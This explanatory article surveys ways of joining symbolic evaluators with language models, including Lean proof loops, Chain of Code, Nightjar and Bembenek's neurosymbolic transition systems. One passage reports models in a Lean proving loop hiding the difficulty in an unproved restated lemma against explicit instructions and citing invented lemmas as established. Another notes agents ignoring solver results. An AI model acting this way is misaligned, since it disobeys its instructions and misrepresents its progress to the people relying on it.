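# Running a symbolic evaluator and a neural network together on shared state

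## Symbolic evaluators, learned components and how they are usually joined

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines a symbolic evaluator with a learned component. The symbolic evaluator, such as a programming language interpreter, logic engine or theorem prover, changes its working data only by applying explicit rules. The learned component is a trained neural network, now usually a large language model, whose output comes from statistical patterns in its training data. Researchers combine the two to prove theorems, verify software and write programs that meet a specification. In these tasks, a machine can check a proposed answer mechanically but may have to search for a very long time to find one.

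In most systems that combine a symbolic evaluator with a neural network, the two take turns, each waiting for the other's result. In a smaller line of work, they run side by side on the same working data, so that each reasoning step has a logical part and a neural part. The clearest formal statement of this design is in Aaron Bembenek's *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc* (2025), a position paper from the University of Melbourne. The changes it would make are easiest to see by comparison with the usual arrangement, which starts with a symbolic evaluator working alone.

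### States, rules and choice points

In a blog post, *AI That Is Simultaneously Logical and Intuitive*, Bembenek illustrates symbolic reasoning with twelve rules:

- Every mammal, every reptile and every bird is mortal (rules 1, 2 and 3).
- Every horse, every dog and every person is a mammal (rules 4, 5 and 6).
- Every snake and every lizard is a reptile (rules 7 and 8).
- Every songbird, every raptor and every penguin is a bird (rules 9, 10 and 11).
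- Socrates is a person (rule 12).

To prove that Socrates is mortal, the evaluator works backwards from that goal, using rules to replace one goal with another. Rule 1 replaces "Socrates is mortal" with "Socrates is a mammal", since proving that he is a mammal would prove that he is mortal. Rule 6 replaces that goal with "Socrates is a person". Rule 12 has no condition, so it removes the goal without adding another. No goals are left, so the proof is complete, and its derivation is the sequence of rules 1, 6, 12.

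The evaluator need not begin with rule 1. Suppose it begins with rule 3 and tries to prove that Socrates is a bird, then picks rule 11 and tries to prove that he is a penguin. No rule concludes that anything is a penguin, so the evaluator must backtrack, which means returning to the most recent state that had another rule available. There it tries rule 10, which requires it to prove that Socrates is a raptor.

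The standard mathematical description of such a process is a transition system, which consists of a set of states S and a relation → between them, where s → s′ means that the rules allow s′ to come directly after s. Here a state is the list of goals still to prove, and the final state is the empty list. A state with more than one permitted successor is a choice point. "Socrates is mortal" is a choice point with three successors, and "Socrates is a bird" is also a choice point. The relation determines only which steps are legal, so a separate search strategy has to choose among them.

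Serious tools such as Lean have the same structure. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which mathematicians write proofs as code that a computer can check. It executes a proof one elementary step at a time, tracks the goals still pending after each step, and accepts the proof if no goals remain at the end (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*).

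With only twelve rules, a bad choice wastes little time. There are eight possible goals two steps below the starting goal, and seven are dead ends, so an evaluator soon reaches "Socrates is a person" even if it tries all seven first. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. With b options at each of d steps there are b^d paths, so three options at each of twenty steps give about 3.5 billion. A prover that may cite any lemma from a large library has far more than three options at each step.

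### Soundness, termination, completeness and fair search

An evaluator is sound if every result it returns follows from its rules and premises. The Socrates evaluator is sound because it reports success only after a chain of rules has removed every goal. The detour through penguins wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. Soundness is relative to the rules, so if "every person is a bird" were added to them, the evaluator would derive that Socrates is a bird and still be sound.

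Termination means that every run ends. The twelve rules guarantee it because each step moves to a narrower category and no path is longer than three steps. Adding two harmless-looking rules, "every human is a person" and "every person is a human", removes this guarantee. The goal "Socrates is a person" can now turn into "Socrates is a human", which can turn back into "Socrates is a person". Depth-first search, the default in the logic programming language Prolog, follows each branch to its end before trying another. An evaluator that searches this way will loop forever if it tries "every person is a human" before rule 12, even though rule 12 would finish the proof in one step from "Socrates is a human".

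That evaluator has also lost completeness, the property of finding a solution whenever one exists. Fair search, which never postpones a permitted option indefinitely, restores it. Breadth-first search is fair when each state has finitely many successors, because it examines every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. Interleaving achieves much the same by doing a little work on each branch in turn. *Certified Semantics for Relational Programming* (Rozplokhas, Vyatkin and Boulytchev, 2020) models the interleaving evaluator of miniKanren, a small logic language, as a transition system and gives a machine-checked proof that its search is sound and complete.

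Fair search makes the order of answers less predictable. *Visualizing miniKanren Search with a Fine-Grained Small-Step Semantics* (Pfingsten and Hemann, 2025) gives a query for which Prolog returns turtle, cat, dog and fish, in the order of the source code, while miniKanren returns fish, turtle, dog and cat. The paper also illustrates that whoever writes the formal description decides what counts as the state. Its semantics puts the entire search tree in the state, including suspended branches, so each state has exactly one successor and the choices are made inside the state.

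Even a fair search may never terminate. If we keep the two circular rules but delete rule 12, no proof exists, and the search will run forever without reporting failure unless it also checks for repeated goals. For many logics, the best possible method is a semi-decision procedure, which always finds a proof when there is one but may run forever when there is none.

### What a language model adds

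The evaluator treats "Socrates" and "penguin" as bare symbols, so replacing every noun in the twelve rules with a random string would not change the run. A language model, by contrast, has trained on a lot of text about Greek philosophers, and if a program prompts it to choose which of rules 1, 2 and 3 to try first, it will very probably choose rule 1. The model therefore contributes good guesses at choice points. If every guess is right, the evaluator takes d steps and never explores the other branches.

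The model may guess a rule that does not apply or does not exist, and it may give a different answer when asked the same question again. Its guess also depends on the words, so replacing them with random strings, which made no difference to the evaluator, would remove most of the information the model uses.

### The guess-and-check loop

The most common way to use such guesses safely is to test them. In a guess-and-check loop, the model proposes a complete solution and a symbolic checker tests it. If the solution fails, the checker returns a counterexample (a specific case in which the solution goes wrong) to the model, which then proposes another solution.

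A toy problem from Bembenek's *Building a Simple Parallel Neurosymbolic Reasoner* shows what the loop guarantees when both sides are symbolic. The guesser has to find which of the operators +, −, × and / turns x and y into z for the data points (2, 2, 4), (3, 1, 3) and (2, 4, 8). It guesses at random among the operators it has not yet tried. Addition fits (2, 2, 4) but not (3, 1, 3), so it is rejected. The loop terminates after at most four guesses. Any operator it returns fits all the points, and if it reports failure, none of the four operators does. A guesser that also used the counterexample could need fewer guesses, because (3, 1, 3) rules out subtraction as well.

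When a language model is the guesser, the loop is still sound because the checker tests every proposal. It is no longer guaranteed to terminate or to be complete, because nothing stops the model from proposing addition again after seeing it fail. In older symbolic loops, such as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (a method for generating programs), a correctly built guesser proposes only candidates that agree with all the counterexamples so far. With a model guessing, the number of rounds has no limit even if there are only four candidates, which is one of the objections that lead Bembenek to propose a shared state.

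How much does the missing guarantee cost in practice? The team behind Tsoukalas and colleagues' paper, most of it at Google DeepMind, built a loop of this kind for research mathematics. A language model edits a Lean file, Lean compiles it after every turn, and the error message steers the next edit. An enhanced version, with a specialised prover and an evolutionary search over drafts, solved 9 of 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions by Paul Erdős. The plain loop later solved the same nine, at greater cost on the harder ones. (The team ran that comparison only on problems the enhanced version had already solved, so it does not show how the plain loop would have fared on all 353.)

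In a sample of unsolved problems, the model often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left that lemma unproved, even when explicitly told not to. Other drafts relied on lemmas that the model had invented but presented as established results. Lean flags every gap, so none of these drafts passed as a proof. The loop let no false result through but made no progress on these problems, which can be expected of a procedure that is sound but not guaranteed to progress.

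Automated provers now rarely fail on problems with known solutions. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that runs an openly available model with no special training for the task. The service proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection drawn from an undergraduate mathematics competition. The average cost was $0.17 per problem at list prices, including failed attempts. Before the service returns a proof, a separate checker confirms that the theorem is still the one the user submitted and replays the proof in Lean's kernel, the small core program that validates each step.

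Across eight benchmarks, the first attempt proved 83.4% of 2,012 entries, and restarting from saved work raised that to 94.2%. Most of the remaining failures are in one graduate probability benchmark, and nearly all of those involve objects that Lean's standard library does not yet define. So although Ganguly and colleagues' loop could in theory repeat forever, this was seldom the obstacle. Any tighter coupling of the two parts has to improve on a loop that is already effective and uses few resources, at least where a formal checker exists.

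### Other ways of joining the parts

The computer scientist Henry Kautz devised the best-known taxonomy of neurosymbolic systems, which sorts them by which part contains, feeds or alternates with the other. Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, extend it and give each type a formula. With f for the neural part and g for the symbolic part, the types that matter here are these:

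| Arrangement | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | y = f(x), with x and y symbolic | A network turns a sentence into a structured logical form |
| Network inside a symbolic program | y = g(x, f(z)) | In the Go program AlphaGo, a tree search calls a network to evaluate positions |
| Symbolic program inside a network | y = f(x, g(z)) | A robot's learned policy calls a pathfinding program when something blocks the aisle |
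| Loop | zₜ₊₁ = f(x, yₜ), yₜ₊₁ = g(zₜ₊₁) | A network proposes traffic signs and a rule engine sends back inconsistencies |

Guess-and-check is a loop in which z is the guess and y is the checker's reply. Authors use the term "sequential" differently. Bougzime and colleagues reserve it for the pipeline, while Bembenek uses "sequential architecture" for any design, including loops, in which neural and symbolic parts take turns and pass data across a boundary.

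A symbolic evaluator and a neural network usually exchange only finished results. AlphaGo's search sends a board position to the network and gets an evaluation back. A checker receives a model's candidate without the reasoning behind it, and returns a counterexample without the steps that led to it. Alternatively, both components can work on one shared state at every step, so that each rule application also adds to the input for the model's next guess. A run of such a system produces a formal derivation together with a commentary in ordinary language. It is an open question how much sharing state improves the reasoning, and whether the record is a reliable account of how the system reached its answer.

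## What it means for the two to share a state

A symbolic evaluator and a learned component share a state when both read the same working data during a run, and a change made by either one reaches the other before the other's next step. The working data is whatever the evaluator needs to take its next step, such as the list of goals in the Socrates example. Designs that fit this description still differ a great deal, mostly in which components may read the data and which may write to it.

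Suppose a language model may read the Socrates evaluator's list of goals but may not change it. When the goal is "Socrates is mortal", the model recommends one of rules 1, 2 and 3, and the evaluator applies it. A bad recommendation wastes time but does no other harm, because only the rules change the list.

If the model can write to the list as well as read it to guide the search, it can make the evaluator's result false. Suppose we ask the evaluator to prove that Socrates is a bird. Rule 11 turns this goal into "Socrates is a penguin", which no rule can remove. If the model deletes that goal, the list is empty and the evaluator will report that Socrates is a bird, even though it applied every rule correctly.

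### Blackboard systems

The idea of a common working store predates language models. In the 1970s, a team at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, which recognised spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reports that the system interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

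Speech is uncertain at every level, from single sounds to whole phrases. If a listener cannot tell "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", there are four candidate phrases: "till Bob rings", "tell Bob rings", "till Bob brings" and "tell Bob brings". Hearsay-II split the work of resolving such doubts among thirteen independent programs called knowledge sources. They communicated through a shared database of hypotheses about the utterance, called the blackboard, rather than by calling one another. The blackboard had separate levels for segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases, and each hypothesis carried a time and a credibility rating.

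Each knowledge source had a condition, which specified the entries it could work on, and an action, which added or changed entries. For the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", one source first divided 2.25 seconds of sound into labelled segments. The new segments met the condition of a second source, which wrote syllable hypotheses. Those hypotheses triggered a third source, which looked up the syllables in a pronunciation dictionary and wrote word hypotheses, typically about 50 at each syllable position. Another source tested whether a sequence of words was grammatical and, if it was, wrote a phrase.

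Many actions were usually possible at once, so the system also needed a control mechanism. A monitor detected each change to the blackboard and queued the knowledge sources relevant to it. A scheduler then estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the one with the highest priority.

The blackboard let any knowledge source add or modify a hypothesis at any level, so a syllable program could change a phrase. In practice, most knowledge sources read from one level and wrote to one level, because their programmers had built them that way.

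Hearsay-II already combined learned and rule-based parts, though it contained no neural network. A training program had derived the rules and probabilities of the syllable knowledge source from hand-labelled recordings, while the parser applied an explicit grammar. Statistical guesses and grammatical inferences were stored together on the blackboard. *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving*, by Erman and Lesser, adds that knowledge sources could link hypotheses to record the inferences between them, and that competing partial solutions could remain on the blackboard together. A wrong word did little harm if it had a low rating and the blackboard also held better candidates. Most later systems that share state with a language model lack this protection, because they store one value for each item and treat it as a fact.

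### Sharing the variables of a program

In *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the shared state is the set of variables in a running Python program. The method is designed for tasks that mix calculation with judgement. For example, a language model can easily write most of a program that counts the sarcastic remarks in an essay, but nobody knows how to write a reliable function that detects sarcasm.

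In Chain of Code, a language model writes a program that calls an undefined function. Python executes the program one line at a time. If a line works, Python updates the variables. If it fails, the language model receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the variables, and generates the values the variables should have after that line. Python loads these values and continues.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a program of three lines:

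1. `answer = 0`. Python runs the line, and the state is {answer = 0}.
2. `answer += is_sarcastic('you don't say')`. Python fails because it has no such function. The model judges the remark to be sarcastic, which counts as 1, and writes the state {answer = 1}.
3. `answer += 1`. Python runs the line on the model's value, and the state is {answer = 2}.

The system returns the final value of `answer`, which is 2. Python treats the 1 from the model exactly like a 1 it had calculated itself.

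The model's values can also determine which lines run. In another example, the task is to count the fruits among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The program loops over the six kinds of object and calls `is_fruit`, which Python cannot execute, on each. The model supplies "true" or "false" for each call, and Python adds the object's number to the total when the value is true. The result is 7.

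Li and colleagues tested variants of the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen for their difficulty. They used text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model that current ones far surpass, so the comparison between variants is more informative than the scores.

| How the system executes the program | Score |
|---|---|
| Python and the model alternate line by line | 84% |
| Python tries the whole program; if it fails, the model simulates the whole program and tracks the variables | 82% |
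| The same, but the model gives only a final answer | 80% |
| Model only, tracking the variables | 63% |
| Model only, giving a final answer | 57% |
| Python only | 48% |

Python alone failed almost all the tasks that need judgement, and the model alone made mistakes that an interpreter does not make. Using both added 21 percentage points to the better of the two single-component scores. (Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step in ordinary language, scored 72%, and the average human rater 68%.)

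Sharing state line by line contributed much less. In one variant, Python tries the whole program and, if that fails, leaves all of it to the model. The two never work on the same variables during a run, yet this variant scored only 2 to 4 points lower. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from having both components available. Li and colleagues expect a much larger difference on tasks that must alternate between code and judgement, such as a robot program in which code must fetch data from a camera before a model can interpret it. That is plausible, but BIG-Bench Hard contains too few such tasks to show it.

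In Chain of Code, the model reads the question, the program and the history of the variables, and it writes the next state. The main restriction on its access is technical. The system passes the state as text and converts that text into Python's built-in types, such as lists and dictionaries, so the model cannot change objects of a type the programmer has defined.

In Chain of Code, the model takes over after any error, not only a missing function. A line that divides by zero would normally stop a program and expose a bug, but here the model would supply some value and the run would continue.

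### Requests that a program can refuse

In Nightjar, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the programmer writes an English instruction in the middle of a Python program, and a language model carries it out on the program's own data. An intermediary between the model and the program controls the model's access. Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, contrast Nightjar with the usual way of calling a language model from a program, which they call isolated program state. With isolated state, the programmer writes code that converts the program's data to text, sends the text to the model, and converts the reply back into data.

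The model does this by issuing requests. A part of Nightjar called the handler receives each request, and either performs the operation or returns an error message. The formal design has six kinds of request:

- Lookup reads a variable, and Assign gives a variable a value.
- Deref reads an object in memory, Ref creates one, and Set changes one.
- Goto moves execution to another point in the program.

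One example program stores a graph of which papers cite which, and repeatedly asks the user for a query. When the user types "Update the graph so paper 5 cites paper 14", the model inspects the graph and finds that papers 2, 7, 8, 13 and 24 cite paper 14. It then has Python add 5 to that set. The ordinary Python code after the instruction prints the updated set without converting it first.

When the user types "Exit, please", the model requests a jump out of the loop. The handler makes the jump and does not return control to the model. An ordinary tool call cannot do this, because it always returns a result to the model.

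Nightjar makes the two kinds of permission explicit. The programmer marks the variables that the model may read and, with a different mark, those that it may write. The programmer also lists the points in the program to which the model may jump. The handler returns an error if the model requests a variable that is not marked as readable, or tries to finish before giving every output variable a value.

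These lists control access to names more than to the objects the names refer to. In the citation program, the graph is marked only for reading, but the model can still add a citation to it. This is because a variable for a large object holds a reference to the object's place in memory, and the model can use Set to change the object through that reference. A programmer who wants the model to inspect the graph without altering it would need a further safeguard.

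Cheng and colleagues tested Nightjar on 25 small programs. They adapted several from the documentation of existing software packages and wrote others to test shared state. They also wrote a conventional version of each program with isolated state, and ran these versions with and without OpenAI's and Anthropic's code interpreters, which execute a model's code in a separate environment. The pass rate is the average share of a program's checks that succeeded over five runs.

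| Version | Claude Sonnet 4: pass rate | Average time | GPT-4.1: pass rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 78% | 8.0 s | 74% | 4.5 s |
| Conventional, with code interpreter | 66% | 36.8 s | 72% | 50.3 s |
| Nightjar | 85% | 25.9 s | 78% | 19.6 s |

Nightjar programs were shorter, averaging 25.1 lines against 42.0, but took three to four times as long to run as the plain conventional versions. Pass rates vary by about 3 points between runs, so the improvement in pass rate is fairly clear with Sonnet 4 and doubtful with GPT-4.1. With a smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B, Nightjar passed only 40% of checks, compared with 68% for the conventional version. With shared state, a model must also work out which data to inspect and how to change them, and a weak model does this badly.

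Cheng and colleagues built two intermediate versions that help to show how much of the improvement comes from sharing. In one, the model can evaluate Python expressions only in a separate environment. To average the variables p, q and r, it has to look up their values and type them into the expression. In the other, expressions run on the program's own state, so the model can write p, q and r directly. Sharing the state raised the pass rate from 72% to 78% with Sonnet 4, which is within the variation between runs, and from 61% to 62% with GPT-4.1.

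A larger improvement came when the model could run whole blocks of Python code, which brought the pass rates to 85% and 81%. At least part of Nightjar's advantage therefore comes from giving the model a familiar and powerful language in which to write its changes. (Both intermediate versions let the model read and write variables through other requests, so this comparison does not measure the full effect of sharing.)

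Sharing has a clearer advantage when the data are large. The conventional citation program copies the entire graph into the prompt. Beyond 1,000 papers, the program could not answer any query because the graph no longer fitted into GPT-4.1's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Nightjar could still answer queries about larger graphs because it gives the model a reference a few digits long, and the model requests the parts of the graph it needs. For graphs of fewer than 100 papers, copying was generally faster and cheaper.

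Changing one entry is also safer than rewriting the whole graph. To add one citation, the conventional program has the model rewrite the whole graph, and any mistake can corrupt entries unrelated to the query. On six queries about a graph of 25 papers, the conventional program passed 33% of checks and Nightjar passed 83%. On school mathematics problems, which involve no program data worth sharing, Nightjar scored 93% and the conventional version with OpenAI's code interpreter scored 92%.

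The version of Nightjar that produced the main results is less strict than the formal design. To improve speed and accuracy, it replaces the narrow read and write requests with two broad ones, one that evaluates any Python expression and one that executes any block of Python code. A handler can easily check a request for one named variable against a list, but determining everything a block of code might read or change is much harder. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the handlers' safety mechanisms "are not complete". They suggest borrowing from operating systems research, where some designs let programs share memory safely by giving each object a single owner at a time.

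### Sharing the activations of a network

In Chain of Code and Nightjar, a neural network writes into the data of a symbolic program. In *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025), a symbolic program writes into the network instead.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word), which the next layer takes as input. Dhanraj and Eliasmith used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. At layer 17 they added a module that reads the hidden state, runs an exact Python function and writes the result back. They tested it on arithmetic problems with two numbers of up to three digits, such as "What is 842 mod 910?", which asks for the remainder when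 842 is divided by 910.

The Python function needs digits, but the hidden state does not store them in any obvious place. A trained linear map, the encoder, therefore converts the 4,096 activations into a vector of 2,048 numbers with a known structure. In this structure, every digit from 0 to 9 has its own vector, and so do the ones, tens and hundreds places. An operation called binding, written ⊛, attaches a digit to its place, and addition combines the results. The number 842 becomes

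x = hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2

where each word and each digit stands for a vector. Binding is circular convolution, which for vectors of length d means

(x ⊛ y)ᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ y₍₍ᵢ₋ⱼ₎ mod d₎₊₁, with j running from 1 to d.

For example, binding (1, 2, 3) with (0, 1, 0) rotates the list by one place, giving (3, 1, 2). To undo this, we keep the first number of (0, 1, 0), reverse the order of the rest to get (0, 0, 1), and bind (3, 1, 2) with that, which returns (1, 2, 3). With the long vectors in the real system, binding scrambles a vector more thoroughly, and the same procedure recovers it approximately.

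To find the hundreds digit of 842, the module binds x with the inverse of the "hundreds" vector. The first term becomes approximately the vector for 8, while the other two terms become something close to random noise. The module compares the result with all ten digit vectors and selects the most similar, which should be 8. The vector for a whole question works in the same way, with one tag for the first number, another for the second and a third for the type of problem:

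x = n₁ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2) + n₂ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 0) + problem_type ⊛ modulo

When the model reaches layer 17, the system takes these steps:

1. The encoder converts the hidden state of the latest token into a structured vector.
2. The module extracts the problem type and compares it with the eight types from training. If no similarity exceeds 0.8, the module changes nothing, and the model continues as usual.
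3. Otherwise, the module extracts the digits of both numbers and runs the Python function for that type. For 842 mod 910, the function returns 842.
4. A second linear map, the decoder, converts the vector for the result into 4,096 activations.
5. The system mixes these equally with the original activations, and the remaining layers continue from the mixture:

h_final = 0.5 · h_decoder + 0.5 · h_original

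The mixture keeps some of the original activations because the later layers rely on information about the question, and a hidden state containing only the solution could disrupt them. For the same reason, Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained the decoder further to make the model's final answer correct.

The effect on accuracy was large. For multiplication, where the model had to give the last three digits of the product, the score rose from 1.1% to 95.6%. It rose from 53.5% to 98.7% for remainders, and from 6.7% to 99.4% for bitwise XOR, an operation on binary digits. The paper's headline figure is 15.4 times as many problems solved as with chain-of-thought prompting or a light form of fine-tuning. That figure is an average of ratios, so a few very low baselines dominate it. In the comparison with chain-of-thought prompting, bitwise XOR alone, at 99.4% against 1.1%, accounts for two-thirds of the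 total. (The headline figure was 24.5 in an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*.)

The bypass mostly worked. A typical remainder question had a similarity of about 1.03 to its own type, while an integer division question, which was not in the training data, reached only 0.57. No question about philosophy, history or five other non-mathematical topics exceeded the threshold of 0.8. A perfect bypass would not have changed the model's scores on unfamiliar problems, but addition fell from 100% to 98.2% and integer division rose from 95.2% to 97.4%. Some of these questions apparently exceeded the threshold.

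The Python functions are exact, so the remaining errors arise when the module reads from the network or writes to it. The encoder misread the ones digit in 0.49% of cases, the tens digit in 1.2% and the hundreds digit in 0.57%. With two numbers in each question, misread digits can affect at most about 4.5% of questions on average. They probably explain few of the failures on problems that required squaring a number and then taking a remainder, of which the system solved only 58.9%. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that a single change at one layer may be too little to redirect a more complex calculation. The later layers still receive half of the original hidden state, and can produce a wrong answer even when the module has supplied the right one.

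Better encoders can reduce the reading errors. Dhanraj (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, replaced the linear encoder with a small transformer. On a modified dataset, the linear encoder misread an average of 0.5 digits out of three at its best layers, while the transformer misread about 0.05 at layers 1 and 2.

### Cases that test the definition

A language model that sends 23 × 47 to a calculator and receives 1,081 does not share a state with it. The calculator receives only the two numbers and the operation, keeps nothing afterwards, and cannot access the model's working data. If a Python session that keeps its variables between calls replaces the calculator, and the main program uses the same variables, each side can change data that the other will use. The two sides then share a state, even though the format of the calls may be the same as before.

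The guess-and-check loop that Google DeepMind used for research mathematics is harder to classify. The model and Lean can access the same file, but the file is only Lean's input. Lean's working data are the pending goals, which it rebuilds from scratch at every compilation, and the model gets information about them only from the messages Lean returns afterwards. If the model instead read the pending goals after every step and proposed the next step, the two would share a state, even if only Lean could change it.

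Two solvers don't share a state just because they receive the same input. Suppose a logic engine and a language model receive the same puzzle, and we accept whichever answer comes first. Each works on its own copy, so neither can use what the other discovers. If the logic engine also adds every option it rules out to a list that the model consults, that list is a shared state, although the rest of their working data remains separate.

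The most awkward case is when the model writes a wrong value and the interpreter processes it correctly. In the sarcasm example, if the model takes "you don't say" literally and writes {answer = 0}, Python adds 1 and returns 1. The model could even write {answer = 5}, and Python would return 6. Python makes no mistake in either run, and the two components still share a state because both can access the data, whether or not the data are true.

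The interpreter's soundness now guarantees less. Its results still follow from its premises, but one of those premises is a value from the model, which may be wrong. The same problem can arise in the other systems. If the user asks Nightjar to record that paper 5 cites paper 14, and the model instead adds 14 to the papers that cite 5, the operation is valid Python but the citation is backwards. If Dhanraj and Eliasmith's encoder reads 842 as 852, the Python function computes an exact result from the wrong number.

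A guess-and-check loop would catch such an error if its checker had a formal test for the answer. Hearsay-II could lower a doubtful hypothesis's rating and keep it alongside its rivals. Chain of Code has neither safeguard, so every later line uses the wrong value as if it were correct. A simple check before storing each value would reject {answer = 5}, since one remark can add at most 1. But no explicit rule determines whether a remark is sarcastic. Even the fruit example depends on what counts as a fruit, because a botanist would include the pepper and get 8.

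A stricter design would let the model read the whole state but write only to a part that the evaluator's rules never use. The model does something similar in Nightjar's traces. Before it changes the citation graph, it stores its plan as ordinary text in a separate variable that the rest of the program ignores. If every symbolic step also updated a text like this, the state would have one part that only the rules could change and another that held the model's commentary.

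## Systems in which every symbolic step also updates a neural context

In Bembenek's neurosymbolic transition systems, the programmer writes an ordinary symbolic algorithm, and a runtime (the software that executes it) pairs every symbolic state with "intuition", which can be any data useful to a learned component. In the simplest case, the intuition is a text log. Each symbolic step adds to it, and a language model reads it whenever the algorithm has a choice to make. The algorithm cannot read the log, so it cannot use anything the model writes there as a premise.

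### Objections to taking turns

Bembenek (2026), in *A Principled Programming Model for Constructing LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools*, uses the string "password123" to illustrate a problem he sees in the sequential architecture. A symbolic program processes the string as a sequence of eleven characters, while a language model also represents it as a poor password. When the two parts take turns, a piece of data has only one of these meanings at a time, depending on which part holds it.

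When a program sends a formula to a model, the model is not guaranteed to interpret the symbols according to their formal definitions. When the model returns a candidate solution, the checker may be unable to read the reasons behind it. Bembenek argues that a checker that could read them could look for a counterexample that shows where they fail. It could also explain the counterexample, which might lead to a better next guess.

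Some recent tools achieve part of this while keeping the guess-and-check loop. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes LORIS, which looks for loop invariants, the properties that hold on every pass through a program's loop and that verifiers need to prove things about the loop. When a proposed invariant fails, LORIS has the model explain step by step why it should have worked. A language model translates each step into a logical implication, an automatic check finds the invalid ones, and the next prompt identifies the exact flaw. LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs in its main benchmark. The translation may be wrong, but this affects only the feedback, because the invariant still has to pass the formal check.

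Other tools exchange pieces smaller than whole solutions. HornCraft, from Jiang (2026), *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving*, works on program verification problems written as logical rules. In one example, a loop adds 2 to x on each of its first 500 passes and leaves x unchanged for the next 500, while i grows by 1 throughout. An assertion fails after 1,000 passes, when x and i are both 1,000. A solver that works one pass at a time needs 1,000 steps to find the failure. HornCraft's model proposes one rule that covers the first 500 passes and another that covers the rest, and supplies the intermediate states so that a solver can certify each rule. The certified rules then lead from the start to the failure in two steps.

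Certified rules go into a store that the model reads before it proposes more. HornCraft reached a certified verdict on 228 of 260 problems that Spacer, an established solver, had failed to settle in 30 minutes. It proved 42 of them unsafe, compared with 22 when the multi-step rules were switched off. Finer exchanges between the model and the solver can therefore improve a tool considerably, even when a strict boundary separates the two.

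Bembenek also objects that a model may ignore the counterexamples it has received, so a guess-and-check loop might never finish. This could happen even with SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a formula's variables that make the formula true, although n variables have only 2ⁿ possible assignments.

In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had models infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. After each attempt, a checker returned strings that the candidate pattern misclassified, and the next prompt contained all such strings so far. The models still sometimes returned patterns that misclassified strings already in the prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore added a repair loop that tests each candidate against the accumulated strings and sends any errors back to the model before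 the candidate goes to the main checker.

With the repair loop, the system found the right pattern in 21, 18 and 16 of 21 runs at three levels of difficulty, compared with 18, 14 and 14 without it. Counterexamples helped even without repair. On the hardest simple patterns, a model given randomly chosen examples succeeded in 3.2% of runs, a model given counterexamples in 23.8%, and the full system in 38.1%. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the full system reached 85.7%. Ignored counterexamples therefore lower the success rate, but the loop is still useful.

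The reason models fail to use feedback is unclear. *Feedback Friction* (2025) rules out several candidate causes, including the model's confidence and its familiarity with the data, but finds no definite mechanism. Changes to the sampling strategy produced only modest improvements. *Position* (2026), a paper on solving constraint problems with neural networks, cites a related 2024 finding by Kambhampati and colleagues that agents with a solver as a tool sometimes ignore its result when it contradicts the model's prior expectations. The paper's remedy is to prevent the model from overruling the solver. A neurosymbolic transition system does this by construction, because only the symbolic rules can change the symbolic state.

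### The paired state

The definition starts from a base transition system, with its set of states S and its relation →. Bembenek adds the following:

- a set I of possible pieces of intuition;
- an initial piece of intuition, i₀, about the starting state;
- a piece of intuition δ(s, s′) for every permitted transition s → s′;
- an operation combine: I × I → I, which merges two pieces of intuition;
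- an operation infer: I → I, which draws an informal conclusion from a piece of intuition.

In the simplest version, I is the set of all texts, combine appends one text to another, and infer sends the text to a language model and returns its reply.

The state of the whole system is a pair (s, i). If the rules permit s → s′, the pair can take the step

(s, i) ⇒ (s′, combine(i, δ(s, s′))).

In the Socrates example, s might be the goal "Socrates is mortal" and i the sentence "We are trying to prove that a Greek philosopher is mortal". Rule 1 changes the goal to "Socrates is a mammal". The intuition for that transition might be "It is enough to show that he is a mammal", and combine adds this sentence to i.

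At a choice point, the system can apply infer to the accumulated intuition and use the model's output to choose what to do next, perhaps together with a conventional heuristic. With the text above, that output would probably favor rule 6, "every person is a mammal", over the rules for horses and dogs. At a final state, the system takes the solution from the symbolic state and can use the accumulated intuition to write an informal summary of how it got there.

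Bembenek's 2026 version makes the model's role in each step more precise. Every symbolic step now has a named action a, such as "apply rule 6", and step(s, a) is the set of states that the action can lead to. A paired step ⟨s, i⟩ ⟹ ⟨s′, i′⟩ has four parts:

1. infer(s, i) = ⟨a, j⟩. The model reads the symbolic state and the intuition, and returns an action a with a reason j.
2. s′ ∈ step(s, a). The symbolic system carries out the action.
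3. λ(s, a, s′, j) = δ. A labelling function λ turns the transition and the model's reason into a new piece of intuition.
4. i′ = update(i, δ). The system adds this piece to the running intuition. The update operation takes the place of combine.

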